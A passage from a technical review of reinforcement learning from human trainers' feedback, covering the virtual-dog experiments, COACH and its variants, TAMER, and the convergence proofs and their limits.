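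Knox and Stone found that trainers became more negative when the agent had a long horizon, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared all the praise a trainer gave with all the punishment, whereas Ho and colleagues looked at the reward for correct steps. An agent that avoids its goal makes more wrong moves, so a trainer who follows the same rule throughout will punish it more. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers did deliberately change their approach, though, and Ho and colleagues' participants, who had at most 100 steps, may not have had time to do the same.

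### Praise for steps that are acceptable but wrong

People's feedback did not fit a simple right-or-wrong model either. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in the first experiment by their pattern of feedback. Seventeen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the model predicts, but another 17 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Only one of the remaining five gave feedback suited to a learner that maximizes reward. A 2019 reanalysis with a different measure of similarity put 15 people in the first group, 16 in the second, and 8 in neither.

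Most people who rewarded steps in the wrong direction had understood the task. Before it began, 12 of the 17 had written that the dog should go to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later. Or the trainers may have assumed that the dog, like them, saw two kinds of tile, and were teaching it which kind was allowed.

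For these people, a reward meant that a step was allowed, not that it was the step they wanted. Suppose a trainer praises every step that keeps the agent in the corridor, whether forward or back. Policy Shaping misinterprets the praise and gives both steps the same high count. It cannot choose between them, so the agent wanders until it happens to reach the door. This failure is milder than a reward-maximizer's because a little extra praise for stepping forward would correct it.

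Yet the learners that treated feedback as evidence did reach the house when people taught them live. The first experiment may have exaggerated how often people reward steps in the wrong direction, because it showed a new dog on every trial and asked participants to imagine that they had just put it there. A dog stepping backward from one path tile to another could then look as if it was keeping to the path, whereas in a continuous session people could see that it was turning back.

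### Praise that fades

The second mismatch is that people rewarded the dog less over time. A trainer who only labels steps should reward a correct step as much on the eighth day as on the third. In the eight-day experiment, rewards for correct steps fell steadily but stayed well above zero. Ho and colleagues ran a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row. When the dog walked the loop on day 12, the average total was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, though correct steps along the path still earned about +0.43 each.

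A trainer designing incentives would also reduce these rewards, so the longer experiment is weaker evidence than the shorter one against reading feedback as reward. Ho and colleagues reply that participants could easily have removed the incentive by making the loop's total negative, and that other loops may still have had positive totals.

Gradually withdrawing feedback is also an odd way to train a reward-maximizer, which will stop valuing an action once the reward for it ends. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work, because he has come to see their value for himself. A trainer who lets praise fade presumably expects the learner to carry on in the same way. Ho and colleagues argue that feedback works best as information about how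 valuable an action is, which tells the learner more than "right" or "wrong" would.

The harm that weaning does to an agent that reads feedback as labels depends on how the agent interprets silence. Advise treats weaker praise as praise and ignores silence, so weaning doesn't damage its policy. SABL is more vulnerable if its settings describe a trainer who mostly praises. With the numbers in the table above, each praise multiplies the odds that an action is right by 9, and each silence divides them by about 4.6. Five praises followed by eight silences would lead the agent to judge a correct action probably wrong. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the trainer's habits but assumes that they stay the same throughout training.

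Fatigue could explain the decline in praise, as it could with Cobot. But participants' ratings show that they knew how well the dog was doing, so they had the information to adjust their praise to its progress. Ho and colleagues proposed extending their model to include the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows.

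## 2017: feedback that depends on how the learner already behaves

Cobot and the virtual dogs had received less praise over time, possibly because the trainers grew tired. MacGlashan and colleagues looked for a change in feedback that fatigue could not explain. If trainers compare an action with what the learner usually does, they should praise it when the learner usually does worse and criticize the same action when the learner usually does better.

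None of the algorithms described so far accounts for feedback that depends on how the learner already behaves. In the general model that Ho and colleagues set out in 2019, a teacher's feedback can depend on the whole history of the interaction. But the learner they built to treat feedback as evidence assumes that feedback depends only on the state, the action and the target policy. Policy Shaping and SABL make the same assumption.

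### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them an example of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, and good dogs took the shortest route around them. Alright dogs also avoided the green squares but took a longer route, which began with a step to the left.

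Participants then watched three preset walks from the same starting square and rated every step with a slider, which the researchers scored from −50 to 50. The first two walks were bad for one group of participants, alright for another and good for the rest. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The table shows how each group rated the first step of the third walk.

| First two walks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
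|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The ratings differed significantly across the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple tests, the group that had watched a bad dog differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other.

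Fatigue cannot explain this, because everyone had rated two walks before the critical step. Tired participants would also be more likely to leave the slider in the middle than to switch from punishment to praise.

The published paper does not give the number of participants, though its statistics would fit groups of roughly 15 to 25. The evidence that people praised the improving dog is fairly weak. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, and the mean is far below the median, so some participants must have punished the step heavily. The evidence that they rated the step higher than the other groups did is stronger, and policy-dependence requires only that difference.

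Later work also found that people's feedback depends on what the learner did before, though not always in the way that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023), 243 people guided a partner toward a target among 64 objects by rating each of the partner's choices. The objects had six features, such as color and shape, with two possible values each. The partner was a program whose third and fourth choices always shared exactly two features with the target.

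Participants' ratings of the fourth choice, on a scale from −2 to 2, still depended on which features those were. The average was −0.27 if the partner kept the feature it had got right twice in a row and added a new one, and −0.93 if it kept only the feature it had just got right for the first time. If it dropped both and found two new ones, the average was −1.32. Sarin and Cushman think participants wanted to establish some common ground before teaching anything new. Comparing the choice with the partner's earlier performance would not produce these differences, because every partner was as close to the target as it had been one choice earlier.

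A learner's progress can also affect whether people evaluate its actions or tell it what to do. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people used both methods to teach social norms to a simulated robot, and their choice depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

### Judging an action against the agent's habits

Behavior analysts, who study how reinforcement changes behavior, teach trainers three strategies that depend on the learner's current policy. The first, diminishing returns, is to praise a good action less as the learner adopts it. The second, differential feedback, is to respond more strongly to larger changes, for better or worse. The third is to reward improvement, which means praising an imperfect action while it is better than the learner's habit and punishing it once the learner has moved past it. (MacGlashan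 and colleagues call this last strategy "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to the Policy Shaping algorithm.)

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), reproduces all three. Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, with values of 1, 2 and 3, and these values stay fixed because its later behavior does not change. If the agent always takes the same action in that state, V is that action's value.

| Agent's habit | V | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
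|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Middle action | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action has an advantage of +1 when the agent usually takes the worst action and −1 when it usually takes the best, so a trainer who signals the advantage rewards improvement. The feedback is also differential, because an agent that usually takes the worst action gets +2 for switching to the best action but only +1 for switching to the middle one. It also shows diminishing returns. If the agent takes the best action with probability p and otherwise takes the worst, V is 1 + 2p and the advantage of the best action is 2 − 2p. Praise for the best action therefore falls from 2 when the agent never takes it to 1 when it takes it half the time, 0.2 when it takes it 90% of the time, and zero when it always takes it.

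Feedback like this would mislead TAMER, which treats it as a fixed property of the action. Suppose a TAMER agent learns to expect +1 for the middle action while it usually takes the worst one, and later learns to expect +1 for the best action while it usually takes the middle one. The two predictions are now equal. As the agent settles on the best action, the trainer praises it less, and the prediction for that action falls below the one for the middle action. The agent then returns to the middle action and keeps taking it until the trainer has punished it enough.

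The ratings of the virtual dogs only partly match the advantage. If the three routes correspond to the worst, middle and best actions, the alright step has an advantage of +1, 0 or −1, depending on the dog's earlier behavior. On average, people rated it positively after watching a bad dog. But they punished it when the dog had always behaved that way, although its advantage was then zero, and they punished it no more harshly when the dog had got worse. They may have combined a fixed judgment that the longer route is wrong with some credit for improvement. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* takes policy-dependence as established and extends the idea to any training signal defined relative to the learner's competence. The experiment supports this for learners that improve, but provides little evidence about learners that get worse.

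### The trainer in place of the critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) to learn from such feedback. It is a modified policy-gradient algorithm, so it adjusts the agent's policy directly instead of first learning what each action is worth.

In a policy-gradient algorithm, a set of numbers θ determines the policy π. The aim is to increase ρ, the discounted reward the agent can expect from its starting state. Sutton and others showed in 1999 that the direction in which to change θ is:

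∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely in that state. The formula therefore favors changes that make valuable actions more likely in the states the agent reaches.

An agent cannot add this up over every state and action, but it can sample the sum by acting. Since it tries its likely actions more often than the others, it divides each update by the probability of the action, so that the frequent ones don't count too much:

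Δθ = α ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a) / π(s, a)

Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and multiplying each change by the same V(s) keeps the total at zero. An algorithm can therefore use the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), in place of Q(s, a).

In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates the advantage. The prosthetic arm's controller did so with the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), in which r was the trainer's key press. The average of r + γV(s′) is Q(s, a), so if V is accurate, the average of δ is the advantage. In COACH, the trainer's signal f takes the place of δ itself, and the agent needs no critic:

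Δθ = α ∇π(s, a) f / π(s, a)

Silence means f = 0, so a COACH agent, unlike the arm's controller, keeps its policy when approval stops.

Suppose an agent in the corridor steps forward or back with equal probability, α is 0.2, and θ contains one preference per action. The softmax formula converts these preferences into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the preference. A +1 for stepping forward raises that preference by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, so the probability of stepping forward rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the probability is already 0.90, the same +1 raises it only to 0.904. Praise for an established habit therefore has little effect, but never weakens it.

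Punishment also has little effect on an established habit, so an ingrained mistake can be slow to correct. A −1 for stepping forward would lower the probability of that action only from 0.90 to 0.896. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* later described COACH agents that occasionally kept repeating one action whatever feedback they received.

### What the convergence argument requires

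If the trainer's signal equals Q(s, a) or the advantage on average, then COACH's average update follows the policy gradient. The policy therefore converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The same holds if the signal equals Q(s, a) − v(s) on average, where v is any function of the state alone.

Q and the advantage are defined in terms of a reward function, which HCRL does not have. The trainer would have to judge each action as if working out its long-run value under a fixed reward of their own. They would also need to know the agent's policy, because both quantities depend on what the agent will do next. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers can only estimate that policy by watching the agent.

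People can be fairly good at estimating how a learner currently behaves, as the ability ratings in Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment showed, but their estimates may lag behind changes in its behavior. In the third walk of the 2017 experiment, all the dogs followed the same "alright" policy, yet people judged them by the first two walks. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the finding more precisely, as feedback that depends on the policies the trainer has already seen. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how trainers' beliefs about an agent's policy differ from the actual policy.

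A trainer can be too generous or too strict without doing harm on average, as long as they shift the feedback by the same amount for every action in a given state. They can also change that amount as the agent improves.

All the participants in the dog experiment rated the same step, so the differences between groups could be shifts of this kind, which COACH tolerates and TAMER does not. COACH converges only if the difference between a trainer's feedback for two actions in the same state matches the difference between the actions' Q-values, which the experiment did not measure. The results are therefore a reason to avoid algorithms that assume fixed feedback, but they do not show whether people's feedback meets the condition for COACH to converge.

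### Delays and traces

To credit late feedback, Real-time COACH assumes a fixed delay of d steps and keeps an eligibility trace e of the updates for past actions. At every step, the agent chooses an action, looks up the state s and action a from d steps earlier, and adds them to the trace:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

It then changes the policy in the direction of the trace, by an amount that depends on the sum f of any signals that have just arrived:

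θ ← θ + αfe

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. The agent keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses which one a signal should use, either explicitly or through the signal's size.

On the robot, d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, so an action taken 0.2 seconds before a signal got full credit. Ordinary signals of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, so an action from half a second before the signal got 63% of full credit, and one from 0.8 seconds before got 40%. A special signal of +4 used λ = 0.9999, so it rewarded more or less everything the robot had done in the session. After two minutes, the first action would still have about 70% of its weight.

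Traces also let later feedback affect earlier actions, much as a discount factor does. If an agent in the corridor steps back and then forward, the +1 for the step forward also strengthens the step back. If the trainer signals the exact advantage, this makes no difference on average, because the advantages of the agent's later actions average to zero. But if the trainer gives the same +1 for every step forward, however well the agent is doing, a long trace can make pacing rewarding again, as it was for agents with a high γ.

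The robot also used an update rule that the convergence argument does not cover. The rule changed the agent's preference for each action directly, instead of following the gradient of the policy, because this made the robot respond to feedback faster.

### Three algorithms and three simulated trainers

Before turning to the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a grid of 8 by 5 cells. The agent had to get from one corner to another along the same edge, avoiding the six cells in between. Three simulated trainers gave different kinds of feedback:

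- The task trainer gave +5 at the goal, −1 for each cell to avoid, and nothing otherwise.
- The action trainer gave the same feedback, plus +1 for every action that matched an optimal policy.
- The improvement trainer gave the exact advantage under the agent's current policy, computed from the task trainer's rewards.

Each combination of algorithm and trainer had 99 runs.

| Trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
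|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Performed poorly, as it tried to avoid ending the task | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement | Slow, and still failing after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Very bad at first, and failed in all 100 attempts in 29% of runs | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the comparison shows how much a mismatch harms learning, but not which mismatches would occur with human trainers. COACH was the only one that did reasonably well with all three trainers, although it needed a different λ for the task trainer. A human trainer would be unlikely to give advantages as exact as the simulated trainer's. The TAMER agent was also simpler than the original. According to the paper's formula, it added up all the feedback for an action instead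 of moving a prediction toward the latest signal, so its failures may not apply fully to the original.

### Five behaviors on a robot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues designed image features that indicated roughly where a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder appeared and how close they were. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller and could pause training. The trainer could not see the robot's perceptions, which were noisy and sometimes lacked the information needed to tell situations apart.

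COACH learned five behaviors with the same settings, each in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer took to check that it worked. The trainer taught three of them directly:

- following the ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near ("push–pull")
- turning away from the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near ("hide")

The other two behaviors combined simpler ones. To make the robot alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, and then did the same with the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them.

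The trainer used lure training, a method from animal training, to teach the robot to drive to the cylinder. They first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4 for the whole sequence. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

With the same image features, TAMER learned the three directly taught behaviors but neither of the combined ones. Lure training failed because TAMER credits a signal only to very recent actions, so the signal could not reward a long sequence. This limit on credit assignment is only weak evidence about whether feedback is better read as an advantage. The failure to alternate is more relevant to that question. While TAMER was learning about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course on its way back.

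### How a reward made TAMER unlearn

TAMER tended to forget with all five behaviors, and the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback after teaching something new. To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues devised a case in which the forgetting happened consistently. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever the ball was present and to move forward if only the cylinder was. They first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a strong signal. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved forward.

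The paper does not give the values the robot learned, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model has one feature for the ball and one for the cylinder, each equal to 1 when the object is visible. The rapid rewards have taught the robot to expect a reward of 5 for staying when it sees the ball, and later training has taught it to expect 4 for moving forward when it sees the cylinder. When both objects are visible, the robot expects more reward for staying, so it stays.

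The single reward then gives a signal of 1, which is 4 less than the agent predicted. With α = 0.2, TAMER lowers the weights of both features for staying by 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. The prediction for staying drops by 1.6 to 3.4, below the 4 for moving forward. The trainer has praised the robot for staying still, but the robot moves because the praise was weaker than the agent predicted. If the trainer had given no feedback, the robot would have stayed still under the original TAMER, which ignores the absence of feedback.

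Diminishing returns would cause this regularly, since a trainer who follows that strategy gives weaker and weaker praise for actions the agent has mastered. With COACH, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely. The label-based methods from the previous section would not unlearn here either, because they count weak praise as praise. MacGlashan and colleagues did not test COACH against those methods, so the robot study gives no reason to prefer the advantage reading over the label-based one.

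The study's only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns. The study therefore shows that someone who understands COACH can quickly teach a robot several behaviors with a few buttons, but not how often a new user would succeed. The trainer's success is still impressive, given how often the robot acts and how little of its perception the trainer could see. The results are also qualitative. The paper reports which behaviors each algorithm learned, but not the number of attempts or any independent rating of the robot's behavior.

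The comparison with TAMER is harder to interpret because the trainer's style suited COACH. Someone who praised every correct action equally might have seen much less forgetting with TAMER. The arithmetic of the unlearning case is the same for any trainer, so the fault is real, but it is uncertain how often ordinary trainers would trigger it. The 2019 follow-up that adapted COACH to neural networks did not settle this, because its trainers were two of its own authors.

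## 2021: proofs that learning settles, and their limits

COACH has "convergent" in its name because MacGlashan and colleagues argued that its policy settles at a point where no small change would improve it. Such a proof does not show how long learning will take. Improvement is also measured by the algorithm's learning objective, which may differ from what the trainer wants.

The time an agent needs to learn depends partly on variance, meaning how widely single updates scatter around their average. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely actions, one followed by a total feedback of 12 and the other by 10. With a learning rate of 1, the policy-gradient rule raises the preference for the better action by 6 when the agent takes it and lowers it by 5 when the agent takes the other. The average change is +0.5, which is in the right direction, but each update is at least ten times that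 size. If the agent happens to take the worse action a few times in a row, it can therefore come to strongly prefer that action.

### Three kinds of feedback and a missing discount

Shah and colleagues asked whether COACH would still find a good policy under different kinds of feedback. They considered a one-step reward for the immediate result of each action, a score of 1 if the action agrees with a target policy and 0 if not, and the advantage.

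Shah and colleagues found that COACH could fail to learn the best behavior, and illustrated this with five states in a row. The agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. According to them, COACH acts as if γ were 1, so it goes left whatever the true value.

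This is true only if COACH's eligibility trace never fades (λ = 1). With λ = 0.5, the later reward of 10 reaches the first choice at half strength. Left then counts for 9, so COACH goes right, which is the correct choice when γ = 0.5. In this example, setting λ equal to γ would always give the correct choice.

Shah and colleagues recognize that λ can discount future feedback. Their deeper objection is that COACH gives an update at step 10 the same weight as one at step 0. The policy-gradient formula discounts later visits to a state, so an update at step t should have a weight of γᵗ. The five-state example cannot show whether this matters because its only real choice comes at the first step.

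*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example in which this matters a great deal. An agent chooses between actions A and B twice and has to use the same probabilities both times, perhaps because it can't tell the two situations apart. At the first choice, A earns +1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and then +100, while B earns +2 and then −100.

Always choosing A is best at γ = 0, when only the first reward counts, and also at γ = 1, when it earns 99 in total. But an agent that uses γ = 0 and leaves out the weight γᵗ learns from the immediate reward at both choices. That reward is 2 higher for A at the first choice and 4 higher for B at the second, so the agent ends up always choosing B, which earns −99 in total, the worst possible result.

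COACH makes this kind of update if the trainer gives one-step rewards and λ equals γ. Advantage feedback does not avoid the problem. Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but at one point they also write, citing MacGlashan and colleagues, that it should converge under advantage feedback. The abstract's claim is safer when γ is below 1, because the original argument for convergence assumes that the agent's updates come from states in their discounted proportions. An agent that learns equally from every step does not meet that condition.

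### How common the omission is

Leaving out the weight γᵗ is normal practice. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library, omitted it. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission, and two made false statements about the gradient. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas caution that their counterexamples don't automatically apply to the complete algorithms, several of which change the update in other ways.

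Designers have practical reasons for omitting the γᵗ weight. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) cites stability and lower variance, and *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) explains that the weight shrinks too quickly to be useful in long tasks. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds the resulting error in proportion to 1 − γ, measured against the undiscounted sum of rewards. This bound is useful at γ = 0.99 but much less so at the values around 0.7 that some HCRL agents have used. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that algorithms without the weight work well in practice and consider why they do an open question.

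### E-COACH

Shah and colleagues restored the weight in a variant called E-COACH, or episodic COACH. At each step it adds the latest action to a trace that never fades, and then updates the policy:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + αγᵗef

Here t is the number of steps since the episode began, and the trace starts again from zero with each episode.

On a robot that makes 30 decisions a second, the correction would quickly shrink the effect of feedback. At γ = 0.99, a signal ten seconds into an episode would have about 5% of the effect of one at the start, and a signal after a minute would have about a hundred-millionth. To the trainer, the agent would seem to have stopped responding to feedback. At γ = 0, which Knox and Stone recommended for most applications, E-COACH would learn only from the first action of each episode.

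For one-step rewards, the proof regroups the updates by action. Take an episode of two steps with signals f₀ and f₁, and let g₀ and g₁ stand for what each action adds to the trace. The first signal changes θ by αg₀f₀ and the second by αγ(g₀ + g₁)f₁. Together they come to:

α[g₀(f₀ + γf₁) + γg₁f₁]

E-COACH credits each action with the discounted feedback that follows it, and the second action's update is also multiplied by γ. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992 that runs a whole episode before learning from it, makes the same update. REINFORCE's average update follows the policy gradient, so E-COACH's does too.

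The regrouping treats the policy as fixed during an episode, though E-COACH changes it after every signal. With a small learning rate, the difference should be slight. E-COACH is also not guaranteed to find the best policy, because it may settle at a local optimum or a saddle point, where some changes to the policy would help and others would hurt.

The proof for advantage feedback uses the same regrouping. The advantages of later actions average to zero, so on average each action is credited with only its own advantage.

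For agreement feedback, Shah and colleagues treat the labels 1 and 0 as rewards in a new task. The target policy collects 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any departure from it removes a term. The target policy is therefore the best policy in the new task. A further theorem states that a policy close to the best one in the new task also does nearly as well in the original. If δ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, the loss is at most Wδ, where W is the largest value, positive or negative, that any policy can have from the starting state. (The proof actually needs the largest value from any state, which can be much bigger, but a larger W repairs it.)

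That theorem assumes E-COACH gets close to the best policy in the new task. The proof for one-step rewards does not guarantee this, because the algorithm could still stop at a local optimum.

### Agreement feedback in a task that ends

The proof for agreement feedback has a more serious gap, which Shah and colleagues do not discuss. It treats the target policy's feedback as an infinite sum, but in a task with a goal, feedback stops when the agent reaches it.

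The corridor from the earlier sections is a counterexample. Its trainer gives 1 for a step toward the door and 0 for a step back, which is agreement feedback. In the proof, the target policy has a total of 100 at γ = 0.99, but walking to the door earns only about 4.90, and pacing earns about 50. The policy that maximizes the labels is therefore not the target policy.

An agent next to the door receives 1 for going in. If it steps back, comes forward again and then goes in, it receives 0 + γ + γ², which is more than 1 when the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.62, which is fairly low. Above that value, the theorem fails in this corridor unless the feedback continues, for instance because the trainer sends the agent back to the start each time it goes in.

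As with COACH, the danger comes from a long trace, which E-COACH needs in order to learn from one-step rewards.

Changing the labels to 0 for agreement and −1 for disagreement would close the gap. Knox and colleagues prove, in their work on learning from comparisons, that if the highest available reward in every state is 0, taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal for any γ. The target policy would collect 0 whether or not the task ended, and each step back would receive −1.

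This repair depends on an accurate trainer. Suppose the trainer wrongly criticizes one right step in ten, and the goal is 19 steps away, as in Knox and Stone's maze. At γ = 1, the correct route would bring a total penalty of about 1.9 on average, while stepping into a pit beside the start would bring a penalty of at most 1. The agent would therefore score better on its own objective by ending the task in the pit.

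Shah and colleagues also compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a 10-by-10 grid, without human trainers. Each algorithm had 10 runs of 150 episodes, each limited to 1,000 steps. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with one-step rewards, as expected, because it considers only the next signal. It also had difficulty with advantages.

Q-learning's success with agreement feedback is surprising because in the 2017 grid experiment, where a simulated trainer added +1 for every correct action, the Q-learning agent tried to avoid ending the task. Shah and colleagues do not give their discount factor, so it is hard to tell why their result differed. They make the same argument about an infinite sum for Q-learning as for E-COACH, and the corridor is a counterexample in both cases.

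### COACH rearranged

A manuscript by Sow and Taylor applies similar algebra to COACH itself. They considered a version that adds up its updates and applies them at the end of each episode. (They call it episodic COACH, but it keeps λ and has no γᵗ, so it is not E-COACH.) Regrouped by action, the total is:

g₀(f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …) + g₁(f₁ + λf₂ + …) + …

This has the same form as REINFORCE, with the trainer's signal as the reward and λ as the discount factor, though without the extra weight on later actions.

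The result weakens the idea that COACH offers an alternative to treating feedback as reward. Whatever the trainer means by a signal, COACH makes the same calculations as an agent that maximizes feedback over a horizon set by λ. The weights 1, λ, λ², … sum to 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.95 is equivalent to 20 steps at full weight. On MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, with its 33-millisecond steps, that is about 0.7 seconds. The special +4 signal used λ = 0.9999, which is equivalent to 10,000 steps, or five and a half minutes.

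For ordinary signals, then, the robot's horizon was about as short as the prosthetic arm controller's. This may have protected it from positive circuits, since an agent with a horizon of less than a second gains little from a loop that takes several seconds.

### What a critic can add

If COACH is a form of REINFORCE, designers can reduce its variance in the way usual for REINFORCE, by subtracting an estimate of the agent's expected feedback. In the example with totals of 12 and 10, the estimate is 11, which leaves +1 and −1. Both outcomes now raise the preference for the better action by 0.5. The average update is the same as before, but the updates no longer vary.

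Sow and Taylor's new algorithm, VR-COACH (for "variance-reduced"), learns this estimate with a critic. It replaces COACH's raw signal f with the error used by the arm's controller, δ = f + γV(s′) − V(s). VR-COACH also has no eligibility trace, so any improvement over COACH could come from lower variance, from replacing the trace with a learned forecast, or from both.

Sow and Taylor consider it an advantage that the agent can keep learning from the critic when the trainer is silent. But VR-COACH still treats silence as f = 0, so the agent can unlearn good behavior when the approval it expects doesn't come. The arm's controller had the same weakness, which COACH had avoided.

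Sow and Taylor tested the idea in three tasks. The last two used neural-network versions of all three algorithms.

| Task | Trainer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 30 runs | Simulated | After about 15 minutes, VR-COACH needed about 120 steps to reach the goal, COACH 140 and TAMER 150 |
| Finding a gold block in a *Minecraft* room, 10 runs | Simulated | All three learned the task, but VR-COACH varied less at first and took the fewest steps |
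| Atari *Bowling*, 10 trainers | Human | TAMER scored above 100 and beat both VR-COACH and COACH |

VR-COACH was faster and steadier with simulated trainers, but it did worse in the only test with people. Sow and Taylor attribute this to the sparse and delayed reward in *Bowling*. The agents were learning from the trainers, not the score, so this explanation holds only if the trainers' feedback was also sparse and delayed. That is plausible, since a trainer may wait to see how many pins fall before judging a throw.

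Any lasting gain from VR-COACH's critic must depend on feedback that differs from exact advantages. Future advantages average to zero, so a critic trained on them has a target of zero everywhere. Once V reaches zero, δ equals f, and VR-COACH makes the same update as COACH without a trace.

The simulated trainers, however, gave feedback that did not depend on the agent's current policy. In mountain car, the program gave +1 if the car pushed in the direction it was already moving and −1 if not. In *Minecraft*, it compared the agent's distance from the gold before and after each step.

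Fixed feedback like this gives a critic a stable target to predict, but it can also create positive circuits, loops that earn net positive feedback. A mountain car that braked just short of the flag would lose a few points and could then earn +1 repeatedly on the next swing. VR-COACH's agents still reached the flag, perhaps because they had not yet found the loop, as was true of many of Knox and Stone's long-horizon agents early in training.

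### Trainers who are noisy, late or changing

The proofs for COACH and E-COACH allow for random mistakes because they depend only on the trainer's average signal. If a trainer presses the wrong key 40% of the time at random, the average signal still has the right sign and a fifth of its full strength. But the agent needs roughly 40 times as many signals as it would with a 10% error rate to be equally sure which key the trainer meant.

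*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reduces the effect of wrong feedback by detecting which feedback is probably wrong. In experiments, it learned with up to 40% of the feedback reversed, provided it also had a small set of error-free examples. A version built on TAMER learned with 30% reversed but did significantly worse at 40%. These results are not proofs, and the errors tested were equally likely in both directions. The paper leaves other kinds of error, and a study with human trainers, to future work.

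Several recent proofs deal with noise by asking many people. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides an agent's remaining error into three parts:

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ)

The first part shrinks as the number of updates T grows, and the last shrinks as the agent looks at longer stretches of behavior, of length H. The middle part, in which L is a constant, comes from human feedback and shrinks as the number of evaluators M grows. Going from 100 evaluators to 10,000 cuts it to about a seventh.

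*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds a similar requirement. Halving the average squared size of the gradient that a designer will tolerate requires slightly more than four times as many evaluators. The theorem always requires at least three evaluators, so it doesn't cover an agent with one trainer. Averaging over people also removes only the errors they don't share.

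In theory, delayed rewards do fairly little harm to learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) studies rewards that arrive late and in pieces, without full information about which action earned them. The paper measures regret, the total reward an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. Delay adds a separate amount to the regret instead of multiplying it, so its contribution to the average loss per step shrinks as learning continues. But the result assumes that the signal is a reward for the agent to accumulate, so an agent could still pace in the corridor.

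*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) considers trainers who improve with practice. In each round, the learner offers two options and the trainer picks one. The size of the trainer's errors shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ−1), where t is the round number. No algorithm can guarantee that regret over T rounds grows more slowly than the larger of √T and T^ρ, and the paper's algorithm comes close to that limit.

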